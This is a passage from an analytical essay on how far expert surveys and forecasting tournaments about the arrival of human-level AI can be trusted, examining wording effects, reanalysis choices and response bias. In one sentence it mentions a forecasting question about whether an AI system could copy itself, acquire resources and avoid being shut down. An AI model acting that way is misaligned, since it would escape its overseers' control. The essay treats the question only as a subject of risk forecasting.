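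A company that spends billions on data centres presumably believes its own forecast, so some people treat investment as a more honest signal. Sarma and colleagues are cautious about this because the companies that invest most are often the ones with the boldest forecasts. The investment and the forecasts can then each make the other look more credible. A company may also spend heavily only because it can't risk letting a competitor get there first.

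### Tacit skill

*Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2023) describes a simple case of expertise. Ed, an expert ornithologist, and Neil, a novice, hear the same song, which sounds to both of them like a predatory bird's. Neil concludes that it is one. Ed concludes only that it is either a predatory bird or a mimic, because years of training have made him alert to mimics. Both are reasonable, even though they heard the same song.

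If Ed's competence is just more evidence, he can tell Neil what he knows, and Neil will then need him less. Many philosophers would say that it is just more evidence, because Ed knows, perhaps without thinking about it, that a song of this kind comes from either a predator or a mimic. Kearl thinks this explanation works for many experts but not for all competence. Nobody learns to generalise from past cases by first learning a rule for doing so, since learning the rule would already require generalising. An ability that basic cannot simply be passed on as one more fact.

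The corresponding expert in AI is a researcher who has seen the field overcome many obstacles, and who senses which ones will yield to more computing power and which will need a new idea. He may be right far more often than he can explain why. If so, a reader would gain from his forecast even after hearing all his reasons, because they leave out the judgment he can't explain.

There is reason to doubt that this skill extends to dates. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, agreed that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only where the environment is regular enough and they get feedback on their judgments. AI researchers find out within weeks or months whether an experiment worked, but neither they nor anyone who might have taught them has ever found out whether a twenty-year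 forecast of human-level AI was right. Their sense of which obstacles will be overcome next year may be excellent and still tell us little about 2042. It may also go out of date if they developed it on small models and the obstacles behave differently in large ones.

If researchers had a reliable sense of which obstacles matter, they should also agree about the main ones. But in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. A few of the researchers may have a reliable sense of which obstacles matter, but a reader can't identify them by asking.

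### A better reading of public evidence

An expert with no private information or special intuition may still be less likely to misread a chart. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% in 2024. A reader might conclude that ability had doubled, but someone who builds such tests would ask how many of the questions were in the training data, a problem that researchers have documented on widely used benchmarks. Unlike the researcher with tacit skill, this expert could explain his reasoning, but the reader might not know to ask. If he forecasts slower progress than she does, she has some reason to suspect that she has missed a consideration of this kind.

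The fallible reader in the earlier example was in this situation when she moved from 0.41 to 0.50 after an expert agreed with her. The expert's advantage shrinks as she learns to read the evidence herself. It also shrinks if he publishes his criticism of the benchmark, because she can then check it and correct her estimate herself. It disappears if they are both prone to the same mistake, as they may be if they learned the subject from the same enthusiastic articles.

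Wishful thinking is harder to deal with than ignorance because it affects how people interpret ambiguous results. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to enter the field, which Sarma and colleagues list among the weaknesses of surveys. Some people may have the opposite wish, for instance because they want their own profession to remain necessary.

A forecast influenced by a wish can still be informative. If a researcher's dates were always ten years too early, the reader could add ten years and use them. His forecast would be uninformative only if he gave the same answer whatever he saw. Some historical evidence suggests that forecasters do this. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding, from a limited set of past predictions, that people tend to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they make the prediction. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern.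 According to Portfolio, the time to an even chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so something has changed the answers.

### Whether forecasts move before or after the public evidence

If researchers have private evidence of progress, their forecasts should sometimes move before the public learns of it. The AI Impacts survey series allows a rough test. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions and went to authors from the same two conferences, and later waves kept the main questions. The table sets the answers from each wave beside some well-known OpenAI releases: the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 2, the chatbot ChatGPT, and o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.

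| Fieldwork | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Releases since the previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | (first wave) |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | GPT-3 (2020), DALL-E 2 (2022) |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | o1 (September 2024) |

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three waves, and Portfolio gives those for the fourth. The 2022 answer was 37 years ahead, so some accounts give it as 2059.

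The HLMI date hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in about 15 months, during which ChatGPT was released. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but this does not explain the jump, because researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents who had named a year for each probability, Grace and colleagues found that a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times.

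The simplest explanation is that researchers reacted to what everyone else had seen. Some of their other answers support this. Respondents also say whether progress in their own area was faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The share choosing the second half rose from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, still below the 67% of 2016. If first-hand laboratory experience had made the HLMI date 13 years earlier, one would expect a larger rise.

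Both surveys also asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay. On average, the expected date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Most of these dates were less than a decade away, so they had less room to move than the date for HLMI. Even so, if researchers had learned of an important technical advance, they would presumably have changed their forecasts for more of the tasks. Instead, the largest changes were in the most general and distant forecasts. The 2023 respondents had also seen a year of public letters about AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation, which may have changed their general impression of the field as much as any research result did.

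The earlier interval fits less well with the view that researchers see things first. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 both came out between 2016 and the summer of 2022, yet the HLMI date came forward by one year and the FAOL date went back by 28. Rose Hadshar's report on a 2022 forecasting tournament quotes a team that noticed, before ChatGPT existed, that the Metaculus date for AGI had come forward by 15 years "in recent months". The team attributed the change to the run of new models. Metaculus asks a different and easier question, and it attracts people who follow such news closely. But its users apparently saw something in the public evidence that did not show up in the answers of the 738 published researchers surveyed that summer.

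The researchers' forecasts may still contain more than public evidence. AI Impacts held no survey between August 2022 and October 2023, so a shift in September 2022 would look the same as a shift after ChatGPT. The people best placed to know what was coming worked at a few companies, and their forecasts would barely affect an average of hundreds. Insiders who had expected something like ChatGPT would also have had no reason to change their dates when it appeared, so the best-informed forecasters may change their forecasts least. And a researcher who reacts to public evidence may still interpret it better than the reader does, just as geologists' maps are worth consulting even when they are revised after an earthquake that everyone has felt.

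To illustrate how much weight a lag should carry, suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern in the table has a probability of 0.8 if the answers reflect only public evidence, and 0.5 if they also reflect private evidence that the widely spaced surveys miss. Someone who began by considering the two explanations equally likely should then give the first a probability of about 0.62. More frequent surveys, such as LEAP's monthly waves, would make this a better test because they can detect a shift within weeks of a release. However, the table cannot include LEAP's spring 2026 estimate of 2050, because it concerns a different milestone.

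Surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic about this evidence, which they consider stronger because independent methods agree. But all three would also have moved together if the same AI releases had influenced each of them. In that case, a reader who knows about the releases has already taken into account most of the evidence that the agreement provides.

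### Laboratory staff, academics and superforecasters

A more direct way to look for private evidence is to compare people who have access to it with people who don't. In its first three waves, in 2025, LEAP compared the predictions of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold the institute used, and the comparisons overlap, so the excess is hard to interpret. Working in the AI industry seems to have made little difference to what people predicted.

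That result counts against large differences between professions, but it is a weak test of private evidence. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for five leading AI companies, and not all of them would have seen unreleased models. Averaging their answers with those of the other 56 could hide any advantage they had. The problem is worse in the AI Impacts survey, which probably under-represents the staff of those companies.

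The leaders of the companies do predict much faster progress than the panel, but people with comparable access disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In the same year Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. Each knew his own company's unreleased results. Those results may have pointed in different directions, but the reason LeCun gave was that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. Readers can weigh that published argument without access to Meta's laboratories.

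Sarma and colleagues go further and say that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If so, access to private evidence cannot explain their disagreement. The claim is plausible, but it is the review's general assessment, not an experimental result. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the human authors then checked and revised.

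Superforecasters, who have no special access, are another group to compare with the experts. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The two exercises used different definitions and different people, but the change suggests that by 2026 neither group had much to add to what the other already believed about the date.

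### Whether experts converge when they exchange arguments

If experts disagree only because they have read different things, sharing their reasons should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months and ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

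Most of the questions were about catastrophes, but a few were about dates. One was when the first AI system would meet four conditions: pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a difficult Atari game in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Another was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers as they stood at the end of the tournament.

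| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year the AI system meets the four conditions | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

After four months of discussion, the experts still thought AGI by 2050 more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. According to Hadshar, the two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most of all on those about AI. The samples behind the table are small, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts for the first question, and only nine of those experts specialised in the field. The groups' median years differ by 14, which is small compared with each group's range of uncertainty of at least 68 years.

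The groups were further apart on risk. In the institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median AI specialist put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. We can infer little about dates from these answers, because two people can expect the same machines in the same year and disagree about what the machines will do. Sarma and colleagues take the lasting disagreement as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to events of this kind. It could equally be a sign that knowing a lot about AI doesn't make people good at estimating very small probabilities.

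The institute also ran a smaller study on AI alone, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which addresses a possible objection to the tournament, that it spread its participants over too many subjects. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a question work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants included a concerned group of specialists, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

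Neither group moved far towards the other. One of their best questions was whether independent evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to a question like this to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Here too the subject was risk, and both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people across most of the economy by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes, including a collapse in population or well-being. The groups may therefore have disagreed partly about how soon such harm could happen, which would make the study more relevant to timelines than its headline figures suggest. However,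 the broader question also helps to explain why these answers were closer.

A much larger study followed in 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts answered anonymously, saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers. By the end they still did not agree on what to worry about most. When asked for their top three concerns, only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so there was some agreement. But it was not much for specialists in assessing AI risk, which is how GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes them. Priorities also depend on values, so experts who agree on every fact may still rank the risks differently.

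### What remains when the arguments are shared

Differences of this size are normal in surveys of AI experts. Sarma and colleagues mention a 2025 LEAP question about the chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. On extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that AI researchers' answers have ranged from 0% to 100%. Larger surveys can hide this disagreement. The band around the average HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because the larger sample measured the average more precisely, not because the respondents agreed more.

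Bayes' theorem shows how people can share all their evidence, agree on how strongly it supports a hypothesis H, and still disagree about how probable H is. Suppose two experts think the recent evidence is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false. If one began with a probability of 0.10 for H and the other with 0.40, their updated probabilities would be about 0.31 and 0.73.

| | First expert | Second expert |
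|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After evidence with a ratio of 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| After evidence with a ratio of 100 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The second expert's odds are six times the first's in every row. Discussion cannot remove that difference if each already knows the other's arguments and accepts their strength. Strong enough evidence makes the difference unimportant because both end up nearly certain. This may explain why superforecasters and experts gave very different dates in 2022, after four months of argument, but very similar dates in 2026, after three and a half years of new models.

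For a reader who has the same evidence, the most useful part of an expert's forecast may therefore be the probability he started with. If he tells her only that he now gives H a probability of 0.73, she can't tell whether he found the evidence strong or was nearly convinced before he saw it. She should ask how much the evidence changed his estimate. If it changed his about as much as it changed hers, she learns his starting assumption from his opinion, and she has to decide whether that assumption is knowledge.

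An expert's starting assumptions may add something to the published arguments. Someone who has watched many technologies arrive late may have a low initial estimate of how likely AI is to arrive soon, and that estimate may sum up more cases than he could list. One tournament team, quoted by Hadshar, traced most of its internal disagreement to a difference in starting assumptions. Some members were "projecting from very recent trends", while others recalled some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had failed to allow for the obstacles. Once someone has stated the assumption this way, readers can assess it like any other argument. They can count the failed predictions, ask whether the people who made them had anything like today's trends to go on, and adjust their own estimates.

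Some assumptions look more like noise. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers. They may have had different experiences that bear on the date, but it is hard to say what those would be, and at least one group must hold an assumption that owes more to where its members grew up or studied than to anything about AI. A reader who consulted a single researcher would take on that assumption along with the researcher's expertise, and could not tell from the answer how much each had contributed.

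## Whether survey answers report settled beliefs

Calling a survey "only a report of beliefs" assumes that the respondents had beliefs to report. Respondents with a settled belief about when machines will match human workers should name roughly the same date however the question is phrased, while those without one may work out an answer on the spot that may depend on features of the question unrelated to AI. The AI Impacts surveys offer a good test of this because the team gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen respondents.

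### Every task and every occupation

In 2023, the average forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a gap of 69 years. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so the groups should have held similar opinions beforehand, and the gap must come almost entirely from the questions.

The order of the dates is odd too. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet respondents expected two occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, to be automated after HLMI. They even gave a later date than HLMI for one task, solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

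The answers are inconsistent as a group, but this doesn't show that any one researcher's beliefs are inconsistent. Nobody answered both the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents who saw both might have noticed the conflict and changed one of their dates. We don't know which date they would have changed, so we can't say which is closer to what researchers believe.

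The groups may also have understood the questions differently. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that instruction is unlikely to explain much of the gap. On AI Impacts' figures, the average forecast for 2051 was a 20% chance of FAOL and a more than 50% chance of HLMI. The instruction alone could account for this difference only if respondents put the chance of a major disruption to science by 2051 at 60% or more (1 − 0.2/0.5).

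A difference in how researchers understand "task" and "occupation" is more plausible. A researcher may think a task is something well defined, such as translating a document, while an occupation includes responsibility for whatever goes wrong. They could then expect machines to do every task long before they could take over every job, without contradicting themselves.

The questions asked before FAOL may also matter. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last replaced. Many chose work close to their own. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The FAOL group had therefore just been thinking about a hard case when they gave their date, while the HLMI group had not. The HLMI group may have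 forgotten the hard cases, or the FAOL group may have dwelt on them too much.

A few preliminary questions should not move a settled belief by decades. Other evidence also suggests that many respondents had no settled belief. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and the team estimates that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey.

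But the answers follow a pattern. In all four waves, the average date for FAOL was later than the one for HLMI, by 75, 104, 69 and 56 years. If each respondent had picked a date at random, the errors would largely have cancelled out among hundreds of people, and the two averages would have been close. Researchers seem to construct their answers in a consistent way, from whatever the question brings to mind.

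### Asking for a year or for a probability

The HLMI date also depends on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. The table shows the median answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, before any curve-fitting.

| What respondents had to fill in | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 10% |
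| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. When others were asked for the probability at 20 years, their median answer was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. After the analysts fitted and averaged the curves, the 50% date was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other.

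The effect also appears outside the HLMI questions. When asked for the probability that retail sales work would be automated by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Asking for probabilities rather than years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The cause is uncertain. People asked for a year may pick small round numbers, while people asked for a probability may avoid high ones for an event they find hard to imagine. Neither habit would much affect the answers of someone who had already thought through how likely HLMI was in each decade.

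Question format can have far larger effects than this. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment in which college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds and could see examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning. However, one of the institute's researchers later argued that very small probabilities are a special measurement problem. That seems right, since few people have a sense of how small one in a million is. AI researchers also have more practice with numbers than the public.

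A factor of two still matters for a date. In the running example, the reader's even-chance date for most knowledge work is 2034, eight years before the survey's latest date for HLMI. Answers to the two formats of the 2023 question differed by 17 years, so she should not give much weight to a difference of eight.

### From three answers to a headline date

A published forecast date also depends on choices analysts make after respondents have answered. Tom Adamczewski examined these choices in 2024, when he reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts.

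The first choice is how to turn each person's three answers into a curve. The gamma curve that the original team used has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of the three points but usually not all of them. The team therefore chose the curve with the smallest total squared error:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the curve's probabilities for the same years. This method treats a five-percentage-point error near 99% as no worse than one near 50%, although the error near 99% changes the odds far more. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1. The fitted curve gave 99.98%, or odds of about 5,000 to 1.

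Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such mistakes, and then more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Both represented individual respondents better, but the average forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the original curves had fitted well enough.

The analysts then have to combine the curves. The original team averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful date, because some respondents answer "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year. Compared with the average, the median reaches low probabilities later and high probabilities sooner, which makes the group look more certain about the date.

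Respondents are deeply split on FAOL. One large cluster gives probabilities near zero that it will happen by 2080 and by 2100, and another gives probabilities near 100%. An average close to 50% is a fair summary of the group, but hardly any respondents gave an answer near it.

His last change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers, giving each wording equal weight.

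| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated date for FAOL is 2110, compared with the published 2116. When he kept HLMI and FAOL separate, his methods gave nearly the same years for a 50% chance as the original methods, so most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from pooling the two. The choice between average and median matters more at the extremes, where it helps move the date for an 80% chance out of the distant future.

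AI Impacts' announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, calls these changes improvements. But Adamczewski has high confidence only in the flexible curves, which make almost no difference. He has moderate confidence in pooling and very low confidence in the median.

He pools partly because people choose between the dates anyway. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader who learned of the survey from those articles would probably not know that a similar question had produced a date seven decades later.

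He also recommends reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, and showing how much individual answers differ. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. In a footnote he concedes that some of this spread comes from the wording, and that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". He replies that useful results require some pooling, and that the original team had already merged the answers about years with the answers about probabilities.

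This is a good defence of pooling as a way to summarise a survey, but it doesn't show that researchers believe in the 2073 date. If the HLMI group overlooked the hard cases, their belief on reflection might be closer to 2116, and if the FAOL group misread the question, theirs might be closer to 2047.

### Time remaining and distance covered

Another way to test whether a belief is settled is to ask for it indirectly. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, pointed out a conflict between direct and indirect answers before the first of those surveys, in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015). Researchers expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. But when the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years, most said only 5% or 10% of the way to human level, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, getting from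 the start to human level would take 200 to 400 years.

People may be too optimistic when they imagine finishing a project and more realistic when they look back at how long similar work has taken. If so, the slower estimate deserves more trust. But Grace listed several other possibilities. Hanson's sample was small, he gathered it in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own views. Researchers might expect a few fast-moving subfields to be enough for human-level AI, or they might expect faster progress for reasons the questions did not capture. Both questions might also be too hard for the answers to mean anything.

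She also suggests that researchers expected exponential growth but did not think of it as acceleration. If a subfield has covered 10% of the distance and the distance covered doubles every decade, it will have covered 20% after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty, and will cover all of it after about 33 years. A researcher who thought this way could report 10% progress, no change in the growth rate and human-level AI in 30 or 40 years without contradicting himself.

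The 2023 survey repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues divided the time by the fraction, which assumes a constant pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, but much shorter than the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

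The conflict that Grace noticed in 2015 had therefore nearly disappeared for HLMI. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the HLMI answers reflect a more general view of how AI is progressing, because human-level performance in the median subfield doesn't mean human-level performance at everything. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant pace probably overstates the time left. The indirect question can also mislead, since nobody has a good measure of the total distance.

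### A share of panellists reported as a probability

Even a carefully considered answer can mislead if it is reported as the answer to a different question. In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked experts what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

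Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The slowest scenario panellists could choose, "slow progress", includes AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs of around eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that such an ambitious starting point might make faster progress seem more normal.

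According to a later addition to the post, a panellist would answer 30% whether she was 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario. Her answer therefore does not show how likely she thinks anything is.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked through the difference. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. Her probability that it will be the most common choice is then

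0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

A forecast of what share of the panel will choose "rapid" also differs from a belief about AI. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't. Given her 23% probability of rapid progress, the average share she expects is 28% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 10). The institute scored forecasts by squared error, so 28% is her best answer. If it had scored them by the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

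Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. As titotal notes, the institute's own report describes the quantity as a share in the question, as the probability of the panel's choice in a footnote, and as the probability of a scenario in the text. If the institute confused the three, many panellists probably did too.

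One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post, speaking for himself, not the institute. He agreed that the results should be presented with a note that panellists were choosing the best match, but said the panel could understand that this covered progress slower than the slow scenario. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. He defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that forecasts of what a group will conclude can stand in for forecasts of the event.

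The institute nevertheless changed its wording in December, after further discussion with titotal, so that the 23% now refers to a share of panellists. The team said it asked such an indirect question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them well. The team also trusts the panel's verdict more than any individual's. The question was one of 18, and the report's main findings had other support.

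The last point is fair, and so is the wish to score forecasts, but a panellist's expectations about her colleagues can't simply replace her own view of AI. titotal suggests asking for both, so that one answer reports her belief and she can be rewarded for the other. The panel's AGI forecast of 2026 avoids part of the problem because it gives the probability that a majority will agree rather than the size of the vote. It still combines a forecast about machines with one about what panellists will say.

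### Who answers

An average could also misrepresent researchers because of who takes part. The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These are below the median of 26% found in an analysis of 199 surveys, but above the rates of around 10% it found for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts, another recent survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

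A low response rate biases the results little if the people who answer think like those who don't. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. The team also paid respondents after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. Of those who started answering in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people could have quit because they disliked the questions.

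Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | How often its members took part |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the overall rate |
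| People in Asia | 84% of the overall rate |

Most of these differences seem to matter little for the HLMI date. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on it, but region did. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. They were under-represented, so in this respect the published date is probably too late.

About 39% of the respondents who gave both a region and a date for HLMI had taken their first degree in Asia. If they took part at 84% of the overall rate, their true share is about 46%. Their dates are 11 years earlier, so adding the missing seven percentage points to correct the bias would move the average by roughly 0.8 years, much less than the effects of wording.

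These checks can detect only differences that the team could identify from public information, so they can't show whether academics who answered had different opinions from those who ignored the invitation. The strongest reassurance is that so few respondents had thought a great deal about HLMI, which makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample. But this also suggests that most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question in depth.

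### What averaging removes

It would be a mistake to conclude that the answers are worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is the claim that HLMI will arrive before 2050. A researcher with a settled belief names a date before 2050 with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false, so an early date from him has a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose that half of all respondents have no settled belief and name an early date half the time, whatever the truth. The ratio for a respondent chosen at random is then

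(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65 / 0.45 ≈ 1.44

The unsettled answers weaken the evidence, so a reader who began with a probability of 50% for H should move to 59% instead of 67%.

Asking more people can restore some of the lost strength, but only if their errors differ. Each answer can be thought of as a sum:

answer = what researchers generally believe + effect of the question + individual error

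If individual errors are independent and typically about 30 years, the average of 900 answers will typically be off by about one year (30/√900). But if the question's wording makes everyone's date 15 years later, the average will also be 15 years later, whether 900 people answer or nine. Inviting more people also does not correct selection bias if the same kinds of people decline.

Using several wordings is better than using one because their effects may partly offset each other, but they cancel completely only if they are equal and opposite. In 2023, answers to one format gave an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, answers to the other gave 34 years, and the combined forecast gave 24. Nothing in the survey shows that researchers' actual beliefs lie between the first two figures, let alone at 24 years. Grace and colleagues accept that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate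 in other fields, but they count the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the survey's averages.

Comparisons over time are more robust because an effect that stays the same from one survey to the next cancels out when we subtract the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier. Even the question format that gave the later HLMI date in 2023 put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. We can therefore be more confident that researchers' expectations shifted toward earlier dates than that researchers had settled on any particular year. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the two dates moved in opposite directions, so those surveys do not even establish which way opinion moved.

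## How accurate AI experts' forecasts have been

An expert's opinion is evidence about a date only if the expert would probably have said something different had the date been different. Nobody can check this for HLMI yet, because it has not arrived. But researchers and forecasters have predicted many smaller developments, such as benchmark scores and the first good machine-written school essay. Enough of these have now happened to show how wrong the forecasts were, and in which direction.

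### When experience leads to good judgment

Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sensed danger in burning buildings, while Kahneman worked in a tradition that kept finding confident experts whose predictions were worse than a simple formula. They agreed in attributing the difference to two things, a regular environment and prompt feedback. Fire commanders have both, but people who pick shares have only prompt feedback, because the signs they rely on have little stable connection with later prices.

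They also observed that professionals can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another, without noticing where their skill ends. AI researchers' skills seem to be uneven in this way.

| Task | Are there stable signs to learn from? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a new model to work | Mostly | Days to months |
| Predicting a benchmark score | Partly, because scores often follow trends | A year or more, if anyone keeps the forecast |
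| Dating human-level AI | Unknown, because there is no past case | Not yet |

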